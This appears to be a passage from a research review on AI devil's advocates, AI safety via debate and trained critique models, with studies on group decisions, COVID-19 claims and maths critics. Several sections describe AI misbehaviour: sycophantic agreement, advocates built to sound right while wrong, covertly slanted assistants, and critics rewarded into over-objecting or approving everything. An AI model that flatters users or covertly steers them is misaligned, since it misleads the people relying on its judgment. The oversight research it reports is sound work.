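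Yet the models criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented those claims in isolation, so they were able to object but did not do so during the conversation. Luthra's best guess is that a model continues in the direction of its earlier replies, so one correction can't outweigh a page of agreement. Luthra did not test this explanation and tried most of the remedies on only one model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

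If the guess is right, the worst time to ask for criticism is at the end of a long and friendly planning session. It would be better to open a new conversation and paste in the plan. A developer can automate this by having a second copy of the model review the plan without seeing the chat. Luthra also found that a model was more critical of claims from AI agents than of claims from people. That result comes from only six agent characters, but it is another reason to present the plan as someone else's work.

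### Opposing the group or opposing its AI adviser

Chiang and colleagues ran an early experiment on how an AI devil's advocate affects people's decisions. They asked 350 people, in 120 groups of two or three, to judge whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction alone and then saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp. The group discussed the case by text chat, each member predicted again, and the majority prediction became the group's decision.

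The researchers had deliberately made RiskComp unreliable by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten prior offences out of its training data. In the pool of cases for the groups, its advice was correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others. Each group judged eight cases, two of them involving defendants of the kind left out of the training data, so the advice was correct only 56% of the time on average.

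Some groups had no devil's advocate. Each of the others had one of four versions, all built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Two versions opposed RiskComp's prediction, and two opposed the view that most members held at the start. In each pair, one version posted three critiques of under 20 words each when the discussion opened, and the other replied throughout. The versions that replied throughout checked whether a member's message contained an analysis of the case, then whether that analysis agreed with the view they had to oppose. They objected only if both were true.

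The table compares each advocate with no advocate. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the advocate had no effect.

| | Opposed RiskComp | Opposed the majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Three critiques at the start** | Groups followed RiskComp slightly more often when it was right (p = 0.062) | No significant effect |
| **Replies throughout** | Groups made more accurate decisions (p = 0.047) | No significant effect |

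Accuracy rose by 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly seven percentage points if about 60% of groups got a typical case right. With four advocates to test, though, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.05 by luck was up to about one in five. The setting also favoured an advocate that opposed RiskComp, because people lose little by doubting an adviser that is wrong 44% of the time.

An adversarial reviewer that challenges its user's plan is closer to the advocates that opposed the majority, which did not help. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have argued too weakly to persuade people, or that being challenged may have discouraged them from talking. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp. But only 40 groups had an advocate of this kind, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. A 2026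 model would also argue better.

Groups with the most successful advocate did not notice that it was helping. Their members rated their own performance lower than participants in any other condition did, and found their teammates' information less useful than people without an advocate did (3.8 against 4.4 out of 5). As in Schweiger's consensus groups, people preferred the smoother discussion to the more accurate one. However, they rated the interactive advocates as more collaborative and of higher quality than the ones that spoke once.

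### An assistant that decides when to object

Córdova and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier experiment, later tested a much stronger model. They asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings across ten qualities.

Everyone saw the ratings for four of the ten qualities, and each member also saw two more that the others could not. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings and B and C had three each, but one member's information favoured A, another's favoured B and the third's favoured C. Members had to pool what they knew to find the right answer, a setup psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups usually do this badly because they spend their time on facts that everyone already has.

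A third of the groups had no assistant. In another third, each member had a private assistant whose messages nobody else could see. The rest had one shared assistant that wrote to the whole group. The assistants, built on GPT-5, were given the qualities the group should discuss but not the candidates' ratings, so they could not identify the best candidate. They could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate by naming the group's favourite and making a case for a rival in under 75 words.

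#### The scoring rule

The system checked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, a copy of GPT-5 scored each of the three actions from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. The scoring guide described 10 to 30 as counterproductive, 40 to 50 as neutral, 60 to 70 as moderate need and 80 to 100 as strong need. The system took the highest-scoring action only if it scored above 70.

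The devil's advocate score rose when members agreed quickly without considering alternatives or raising objections. It fell when they were already disagreeing, when the discussion had just begun, when there was no proposal to challenge yet, or when the assistant had played devil's advocate within about the last five messages. Suppose all three members settle on B after a dozen messages and nobody has mentioned A. The model might score a devil's advocate message at 85 and a summary at 50, so the system would write the case for A. Before posting a message, the system checked whether anyone had written in the meantime. If so, it discarded the message and scored the conversation again.

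Córdova and colleagues chose the threshold of 70 from the scoring guide and adjusted the system using trial conversations. They did not test whether 60 or 80 would lead to better decisions. The conditions for objecting would also suit a reviewer with one user. It could object when the user is about to commit without having considered an alternative, and keep quiet while the user is still exploring.

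#### The results

Without an assistant, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 56.5% with either kind of assistant. The difference was statistically significant for each kind (p = 0.022) and for both combined (p = 0.009).

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and members earned a bonus for doing so. An assistant could therefore raise the score by helping groups agree, as well as by helping them find the right answer. The published odds ratios for unanimous voting make it possible to work out how many groups agreed on a wrong candidate:

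| Out of 46 groups | No assistant | Private assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Most of the change is a fall in split votes. Among unanimous groups, the share that chose the right candidate rose only slightly, from 65% without an assistant to 70% and 68% with one. About three-quarters of the extra unanimous groups were right, compared with the third or so expected if the assistants had simply pushed people into agreeing on anyone. But there is little sign that the assistants made a unanimous decision more trustworthy, which is what a devil's advocate is supposed to do.

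The chat logs fit this reading. Groups with either kind of assistant sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate than groups without one. Groups with a shared assistant also revealed more of the hidden facts about the best candidate, averaging 2.3 compared with 1.7 for groups without an assistant. Groups with private assistants averaged 1.9, which was not significantly higher than 1.7, but they repeated commonly known facts about half as often.

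The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the devil's advocate, because every assistant could also summarise and nudge. Nearly everyone saw a summary. With private assistants, 56% of people saw a devil's advocate message and 22% saw a nudge, compared with 76% and 59% with a shared assistant. Accuracy was identical in the two conditions even though more people saw an objection with the shared assistant, which faintly suggests that the objections were not the main cause. The summaries gave people a running list of who was exceptional at what, which would be a great help in a task that comes down to counting.

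To isolate the effect of the devil's advocate, researchers would need another condition in which the assistant only summarised and nudged, as well as many more people. If the devil's advocate accounted for half of the 24-point gain, they would need about 270 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect.

Participants preferred the shared assistant on all eight survey questions, seven of them by a significant margin. Some people with private assistants disliked that each member was getting different messages. The groups were made up of strangers who met once, for a task with a definite right answer. A management team arguing about a new branch has neither advantage, because its question has no known right answer and its members will remember who disagreed with whom.

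### Supporting a junior member who disagrees

Lee and colleagues studied groups in which disagreeing is risky. They divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a new team leader and a contractor. The instructions steered seniors towards the safe option and juniors towards the bold one, and the seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus.

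Every group did one task without AI and the other with one of two systems built on GPT-4o. In half the groups, the assistant posted its own counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the assistant did the same, but the junior could also send it objections privately. It reworded these and posted them as its own so that the junior could dissent without being identified. The seniors did not know this was possible.

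| Juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Junior's objections posted as the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier when the assistant made its own arguments. One said this made them feel they weren't the only person who stood out. But when the assistant secretly passed on the juniors' objections, they felt less safe and less influential, apparently because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Another said the words carried less weight because they did not come from a person.

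This reverses Nemeth's problem, because the dissent was sincere but reached the seniors in the voice of a machine they expected to disagree. Only 12 juniors used each system, so the averages are rough, and the explanation comes from interviews rather than a direct test. The tasks had no right answer, so Lee and colleagues could not measure whether any decision improved. The groups' final choices matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

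## Letting two AI advocates argue both sides

A devil's advocate attacks the user's view and leaves the user to defend it. This works poorly for users who can't tell a good objection from a bad one. In a debate, a second AI advocate defends the view, and the user hears both sides before deciding.

### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method to help people supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge alone. Two copies of a model each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards that copy.

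"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One advocate proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to follow only the line of argument that decides the choice, without a full list of each place's merits.

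All this depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. If they are, an advocate does best by being honest. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. Suppose one advocate makes a statement x in favour of "yes" and the other makes a reply y. The answer "yes" wins if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

meaning that for question q there is some x that leaves the judge H saying "yes" whatever the reply. Longer debates add more alternating steps. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can settle problems in a class called NP. One who referees a long debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is much larger. In the same way, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a move is good, but can count the score after two experts have played the game out. Real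 advocates miss replies and real judges make mistakes, so whether debate works with people is a matter for experiment.

The 2018 experiment used no people. A program tried to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying advocate took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer later.

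### How later experiments run a debate

Most later experiments follow roughly these steps.

1. The judge reads the question and records a first answer, usually with a level of confidence.
2. The researchers assign each advocate one of two answers, so one advocate has to defend the wrong one.
3. Both advocates write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.
4. The advocates rebut each other over several rounds. In some versions the judge can question either of them.
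5. The judge gives a verdict and a new level of confidence.

In consultancy, a single advocate argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed it to represent a worst case in which an assistant has learned to sound right instead of being right.

The scoring rule also gave judges a reason to report their confidence honestly. A judge who assigned probability p to the right answer after requesting t extra rounds scored log₂(p) − 0.05t. With no extra rounds, a judge who was 90% sure scored −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, so overstating confidence risked a large penalty. The 0.05 deduction per round discouraged judges from prolonging the debate indefinitely. For a judge already 80% sure of the right answer, another round improved the score only if it raised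 that probability to at least about 83%.

The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the advocates could read. With human advocates, many of them from New York University's debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. With GPT-4 as the advocate, accuracy did not differ between the two. A third of the judges' mistakes in human debates came when the judge stopped early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides. An assistant could prevent some of these mistakes by requiring one more round whenever the user changes their mind.

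AI advocates soon did better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo on the same kind of question. People were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy (a single advocate) and 60% with no advocate. The researchers also made the advocates more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancies.

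In both experiments the advocates could quote passages from the hidden story, and software marked the genuine quotations. Debate therefore gave judges facts they could not get otherwise. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the advocates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another weakness, the obfuscated argument. An advocate for a wrong answer can build a case so long and tangled that its opponent has no short rebuttal, even though it contains a mistake.

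### When the judge is the user

Unlike a judge who knows nothing about a story, a user already has an opinion, and Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives some grounds for this worry. It found that people seldom changed their minds when correct AI advice opposed them, across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. Independent people brought in to break the tie tended to side with the AI when it was right, but they were worse than the original decision-makers at rejecting wrong advice.

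A designer can adapt debate for a user by having one advocate defend the user's own answer. In the café owner's case, the system hides the owner's confidence figure from both advocates. One copy of the model argues for opening the shop and another for staying with one café, both using the same accounts and customer counts. If the opposing advocate points out that three cafés on the street have closed, the owner's advocate might be able to reply that high rents closed them and that the plan already allows for the rent. A lone devil's advocate has no reason to mention this. After a few rounds, the owner gives a new confidence figure. For an expensive decision, a colleague with no stake in the plan could also read the debate and give a separate verdict.

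### A test with COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges who already held views about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the advocates and had reference sources to cite. There were 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy, each with three rounds and lasting about 11 minutes.

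| Set-up | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One advocate, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| One advocate, agreeing with the judge's first answer | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| One advocate, opposing the judge's first answer | 62.8% | 58.7% |

Debate did better than consultancy, in which the judge hears only one advocate, mostly because fewer judges abandoned right answers. Among judges who were right and strongly confident, 13.1% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy. The gap was wider among less confident judges. Debate did not correct significantly more wrong answers than consultancy at any level of confidence.

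Judges with mainstream beliefs benefited most. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 71% with debate but fell from 63% to 56% with one advocate. Sceptical judges improved with both methods, with no significant difference between the two. Each person judged several claims, so the 896 sessions are somewhat weaker evidence than 896 independent sessions would be.

### Why constant opposition can lower accuracy

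The 223 sessions in which the lone advocate opposed the judge closely match the case of a devil's advocate who always objects. The judge started out wrong in 83 of them and switched to the right answer in 62 (74.7%). In the other 140, the judge started out right but stayed right in only 69 (49.3%), and gave up the correct answer after hearing the advocate in the remaining 71. The number of right answers therefore fell from 140 (62.8%) to 131 (58.7%).

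Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. But 60% of the judges who faced disagreement gave up their first answer, so they seem to have resisted too little.

The advocate was more persuasive when it was right, which is encouraging, but users started with more right answers than wrong ones. At these rates, gains and losses balance when 0.747 / (0.747 + 0.507), or about 60%, of users start out right. If half do, constant opposition raises accuracy by 12 percentage points. If 80% do, it lowers accuracy by about 26 points. A designer who expects users to be right more often than not should be very reluctant to offer a reviewer like this.

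An objector that speaks only when it has found a fault could do much better, even if its objections are no more persuasive. Suppose it objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and that users respond to its objections as these judges did. It would correct 45% of the mistaken users and mislead 10% of the others. In a group that starts at 62.8%, accuracy would rise by about ten points, and the break-even point would rise to 82%. Whether the reviewer helps depends on the ratio between its two rates of objecting. For users who are right 90% of the time, it must be about six times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one just to break even.

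Those objection rates are invented, and users might treat a selective reviewer differently. If they learn that it rarely objects, they may give in more readily when it is wrong.

### A test with unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics on which people were likely to have only weak opinions, such as nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advocates and wrote up to 100 words a turn for three turns. The researchers collected 507 human judgments, one per person, across five experiments, but the main comparison involves 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a single advocate.

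Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With one advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less among people who read a debate, from 58 to 68.

The debate group started below the 50% that coin-tossing would give, so part of its gain might seem to be a drift back towards chance. However, random switching would have cost right answers at the same rate as it fixed wrong ones, and that did not happen. The published percentages make it possible to work out the reversals and set them beside those from the COVID-19 study:

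| Set-up | Wrong judges who came right | Right judges who went wrong | Helps if fewer than this share start out right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate opposing the judge (Rahman and colleagues) | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) | 60% |
| Debate, mainstream judges only (Rahman and colleagues) | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) | 76% |
| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 77% |

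Debate corrected fewer mistakes than constant opposition but did far less damage. The two debate figures in the last column agree closely, partly by chance. If four more people in the smaller study had abandoned right answers, its break-even point would have been 63%. Even with a break-even point of 77%, debate would on average harm users who are usually right about the topic, as many experts are in their own field.

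Carro and colleagues also put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three, without having them confer, and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When groups discussed the question after reading a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62% and their confidence went up. For a user who can consult colleagues, it is probably better to collect their verdicts separately than to hold a meeting.

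Results with AI judges were mixed. When the judges had no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. Three other commercial models barely changed, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. All these models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might judge better. For now, a designer shouldn't assume that a model can read the debate and give the user a reliable verdict.

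### An experiment in which both sides made no overall difference

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned an AI model and could revise their answers. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Before the conversation, half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

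People who read both sides got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for the rest and 75% for the model alone. The difference between the two groups was not significant, but people who read both sides were more accurate when the model's answer was wrong (p < 0.001). They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. Someone starting at 50% would on average have moved to about 74% after reading both sides, and to about 83% without them.

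The benefit when the model was wrong came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, so it needs to be replicated. Also, in 20 of the 72 cases where people were right although the model had originally been wrong, the model switched to arguing for the right answer when they questioned it. But Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with AI judges. Debate helped when the model under review was wrong and hurt when it was right, though Recchia and colleagues found no such loss.

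### What explains the difference

The studies probably disagree mostly because they compared debate with different alternatives. In the COVID-19 and science experiments, the lone advocate was wrong half the time by design, so a person who always believed it would have scored 50%. A person who always believed Recchia and colleagues' model would have scored 75%. Debate is much more useful when the alternative is an adviser that is wrong half the time.

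When an AI adviser is right on three questions in four, losing a percentage point of accuracy on those questions lowers overall accuracy three times as much as gaining a point on the rest raises it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI of the same accuracy, in which people who overrode its advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. How the advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. If showing people both sides only makes them more doubtful, it will help them when the adviser is poor but harm them when it is good.

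The debates also differed. Recchia and colleagues' participants read one argument for each answer, with no rebuttals, and then talked to a model that usually favoured one side. In the other two experiments, the advocates answered each other for three rounds. Rebuttal should matter, because the method relies on one advocate exposing the other's mistakes, but none of these studies compared debates with and without it.

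Better information is a weaker explanation. GPT-4o had reference sources in the COVID-19 experiment, while Recchia and colleagues' participants had nothing to check claims against. But debate helped in the science experiment even though Claude Opus 4.5 had no special access to the answers. However, Opus 4.5 was far more capable than GPT-3.5, the model that Recchia and colleagues' participants questioned, so it may have had more knowledge and produced better arguments.

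Neither comparison quite fits an everyday assistant, which is right more than half the time but tends to take the user's side. The sessions in which Rahman and colleagues' advocate agreed with the judge come closest, and they barely changed accuracy. A debate would probably compare well with a flattering assistant, but it might add little over an assistant that first gave its own honest verdict.

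### Undisclosed slants

An assistant can also argue for one side without disclosing it. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes experiments in which Democrats and Republicans discussed political decisions with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which. People tended to move towards the model's slant, even when it opposed their own party's views. Each person talked to only one model. Political choices have no agreed right answer, so the experiments show that the models influenced people but not whether they improved or worsened people's judgment. The results are still a reason to tell users which side each advocate has been assigned.

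### Lopsided questions and more than two options

Giving each side an advocate and the same number of words makes a question look evenly balanced, though often it isn't. Even if the café's accounts clearly show that a second shop would lose money, a capable model can write three fluent paragraphs in favour of opening it, and the owner may conclude that the question is still unsettled.

Assigning two AIs to opposite sides hides any agreement there might have been between them, which can be useful to hear. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people saw several AI advisers' predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending and dating. They switched their answers most when the advisers all agreed, which is a sign of pressure to conform. But on reoffending and dating, relying on that agreement improved accuracy.

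The original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, handles this better than most of the experiments that followed because it lets each advocate choose its own answer, even if both choose the same one. An assistant could adapt this by separately asking several copies of a model for a verdict and holding a debate only if they disagree. If they all agree, it can tell the user so and give the strongest objection to their view. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

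Many decisions also have more than two options. Each question about the stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment came with four possible answers, and the researchers kept only the right one and the most tempting wrong one, so the judges could be sure that one of the two advocates was right. The café owner can't be sure of that, because a debate over whether to open the shop may never mention running a street stall for a week, which could be better than opening or not opening.

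Holding a series of debates is slow, and errors build up. With four options in a knock-out contest, the user has to judge three debates, which would take 33 minutes at the pace of the COVID-19 sessions. The best option has to win two debates, so if the user picks the better of two options 70% of the time, it wins the contest only 49% of the time. It is faster to let each advocate propose any option, as in the holiday example, and to ask the user for a list of alternatives before the debate starts.

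Plans are also hard to debate because the case for one often rests on many small considerations, none of them decisive, while a debate tends to narrow to a single point of dispute. Irving and colleagues suggest having one advocate summarise all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. They were unsure whether this would work when the considerations don't simply add up. A debate could settle whether commuters stop for coffee, but the café's owner would still have to weigh that against the rent, the staffing and the risk of losing the savings that support the first shop.

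<!-- Note for the editor: the 2,500-person trials of politically slanted assistants are left out. The research tool marked what appears to be the full paper "not to be used", and nothing shows that its abstract is exempt. If the study is cleared, it belongs under "Undisclosed slants". -->

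## Training and grading models that write critiques

Developers train a critique model to find real faults in a piece of work, so it should report none when there are none. It is free to agree with the work, unlike a debater, who has to argue an assigned side, or a devil's advocate, who has to object regardless of what they find.

That freedom matters because constant opposition lowered accuracy in the COVID-19 experiment, where most people were right at the start. To be selective, a critic has to tell sound work from faulty work, then describe the fault well enough for someone to fix it. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, and much of the research on training aims to produce models that do both well.

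### Early critique models

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained some of the first critique models in 2022, using human-written critiques of short summaries. People evaluating summaries found about 50% more flaws with the models' critiques than they did unaided, a gain in recall, according to Recchia, Mangat and colleagues in *FindTheFlaws* (2025). Summaries are fairly easy to check, since the reader can compare each objection with the original text.

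In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved on to computer code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them, so the researchers knew which bugs a critique should find. People then compared critiques, and the researchers trained a reward model on those preferences and trained the critic to write critiques that scored highly. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported more problems that didn't exist.

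The researchers could adjust this trade-off without retraining the model. They had it write many candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

R(c) + λn(c),

where R(c) is the reward model's score for critique c, n(c) is the number of passages of code that the critique marks as faulty, and λ is a bonus for each marked passage. A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and invent more. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and invented fewer. But they were programmers, who could check whether an alleged bug was real. A café owner can't test an alleged flaw in a business plan so easily.

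### How Critique-RL trains a critic

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics without human raters by using maths problems, whose answers a program can check. One model, the actor, solves the problems and doesn't change while the critic is learning. After the critic has imitated 6,000 example critiques to get started, training repeats these steps:

1. The actor reads a problem x and writes a solution y.
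2. The critic reads both and writes a critique c. It judges each step, gives a verdict on the final answer and suggests improvements.
3. The actor reads the critique and writes a revised solution y′.
4. The program compares the solutions with the known answer. It sets r(y) to 1 if the original is right and 0 if it is wrong, and does the same for r(y′).
5. Training makes critiques that earned a high reward more likely.

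The obvious reward is whether the revised answer is right. Xi and colleagues tried this and two variations.

| What happened to the answer | Reward for a right revised answer | Reward for improvement | Extra reward for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, and stayed right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, and stayed wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

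None of these rewards worked well. Rewarding a right revised answer made the critic too cautious: it caused fewer right answers to be changed to wrong ones, but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. Rewarding improvement did the same, as expected, because the two rewards differ only by the score of the original answer, which the critique cannot change. The actor got about two-thirds of the school-level problems in this test right without help, so a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones does fairly well by approving everything.

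The extra reward for corrections made the critic push for changes too often. The critic earns 1 for fixing a wrong answer and gives up only 0.2 for spoiling a right one. As before, let p be the share of answers that start out right, h the share of wrong answers that pushing would fix, and k the share of right answers it would spoil. Pushing raises accuracy only if (1 − p)h > pk, but it raises the critic's reward whenever (1 − p)h > 0.2pk. If h and k are equal, pushing raises the critic's reward as long as fewer than 83% of answers start out right, but it lowers accuracy once more than half do.

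Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right solutions or wrong ones, and worse at judging the others. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the verdict first, with a reward that ignores the revision:

r_dis = 1 if the critic's verdict on y matches r(y), and 0 otherwise.

Then they added the reward for useful feedback while keeping a smaller one for the verdict:

r(y′) + 0.2 × r_dis.

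Each stage also has a small penalty for drifting from the model it started with, so that the critic keeps its ability to judge while it learns to advise.

A critic can now earn at most 1.2. If it wrongly condemns a correct solution and the actor ignores it, it still earns 1, so a false alarm that doesn't harm the answer lowers its reward by only 0.2. Human users have to read every objection, so a designer building a critic for them would probably want a weight well above 0.2.

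#### Results

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got the right answer, and how often the Critique-RL critic gave the right verdict on its first attempt.

| Problems | No critic | Critic trained only on examples | Critique-RL | Critique-RL verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 90.4% |
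| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% | 78.1% |

Critique-RL raised accuracy by an average of nine percentage points over having no critic. Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt, so the critic trained only on examples is the better comparison. Critique-RL beat it by six to nine points. On algebra, the critic trained only on examples did worse than no critic. On two sets of problems unlike those in training, Critique-RL's average gain over no critic was 5.7 points, mostly from easy word problems, where accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7%. On questions about theorems, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 21.4%.

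The order of training matters less than one might expect. The full method reached 48.6% with a smaller model on the MATH problems. This fell to 47.6% without the verdict stage and to 45.9% without the feedback stage.

A critic whose verdicts are 85% accurate still raises many false alarms when most of the work is sound. If 80 of 100 plans are good and the critic misjudges 15% of both the good and the bad ones, about four in ten of its alarms will be false.

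Another obstacle to using such a critic with people is that Xi and colleagues trained the actor to revise its work in line with the critiques it received. Users follow critiques less reliably, and some are much easier to sway than others. The radiologists in an earlier experiment hardly changed their assessments when an AI disagreed with them, while most of the judges in the COVID-19 experiment gave way. A critic that has learned how hard to push one listener may therefore push another too hard or not hard enough.

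### Keeping only critiques that lead to right answers

A simpler approach is to generate many critiques, throw away the bad ones and train on the rest. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used a filter with two checks. A small model criticises a larger model's answer, and the larger model revises it. The system keeps the critique only if

h = r_out × r_rub = 1.

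Here r_out is 1 if the revised answer is correct, and r_rub is 1 if the critique meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness in revising the answer. Multiplying them means a critique has to pass both checks. The rubric is meant to reject a vague remark that happened to come before a lucky correction, while the answer check rejects a critique that sounds useful but leads the model to a wrong answer.

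The first check doesn't test whether the original answer was wrong. If the larger model's answer was right and the model keeps it, a critique that invents a fault still passes, and only the rubric can reject it. A developer who wants the critic to learn when not to object should also compare the critic's verdict with whether the original answer was correct, as Critique-RL does.

Jin and colleagues used the surviving critiques to train the larger model, rather than the critic, to answer as if it had already received the criticism. On a test of following instructions, the larger model's average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, its average score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the last round of training.

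They also showed how much a bad critique can hurt. On another set of science questions, they gave a model four attempts and counted a success if any was right. The model succeeded on 75% of questions without critiques. The success rate rose to 80% when they reused critiques that had fixed a wrong answer, where they could find one, and fell to 68% with critiques that had spoiled a right answer. They chose the critiques by looking at results on the same questions, so the gap is wider than a real filter could achieve.

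The nearest evidence on training a critic comes from Xi and colleagues, who repeatedly retrained a critic on those of its own critiques that led to right answers. This method, which uses no rubric, beat training on examples alone on the competition and school problems, but on algebra the actor scored 57.9% with the critic and 63.4% without one. Adding a rubric might help, though neither team tried that.

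### Arguments with no answer key

Both methods require a known right answer, which a maths problem has but a plan for a second café lacks, at least until the café has been open for a year or two. Even then, one success or failure is weak evidence of whether an objection was sound, because a good plan can fail through bad luck. If the owner drops the plan, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

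Tools can check some parts of a plan to open a second café. A program can recalculate the break-even point, and a search can confirm that three cafés on the street have closed. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training and guiding models with written feedback, points out that criticism based on tool results works only where there is something definite to check. No calculation can show whether customers would find the second café as pleasant as the first. The survey also warns that a model criticising its own work will miss faults that come from its own blind spots.

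One substitute for an answer key is a set of arguments whose faults experts have already marked. Recchia and colleagues built five such datasets in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, the invented language from their experiment on two-sided arguments. With the faults marked, a grader can tell whether a critic found the real problem or only reached the right verdict. Suppose a critic rejects the café plan over its staffing, when the real fault is the estimate of customers. Critique-RL's verdict reward would give the critic full credit, but the owner might fix the staffing and open the café anyway.

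A designer could grade a critique model by planting known faults in sound plans. Recall is then easy to measure. Precision is harder, because an objection that doesn't match a planted fault may be mistaken or may identify a real fault that nobody planted, and an expert has to decide which.

### The LMCA benchmark

The other substitute is to have experts grade the objections directly. People who disagree about free will or the best moral theory can often agree on whether a particular argument is good. This is the idea behind Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, created with Anthropic. It has 560 positions, mostly on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rate each argument from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues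 set out in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025).

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
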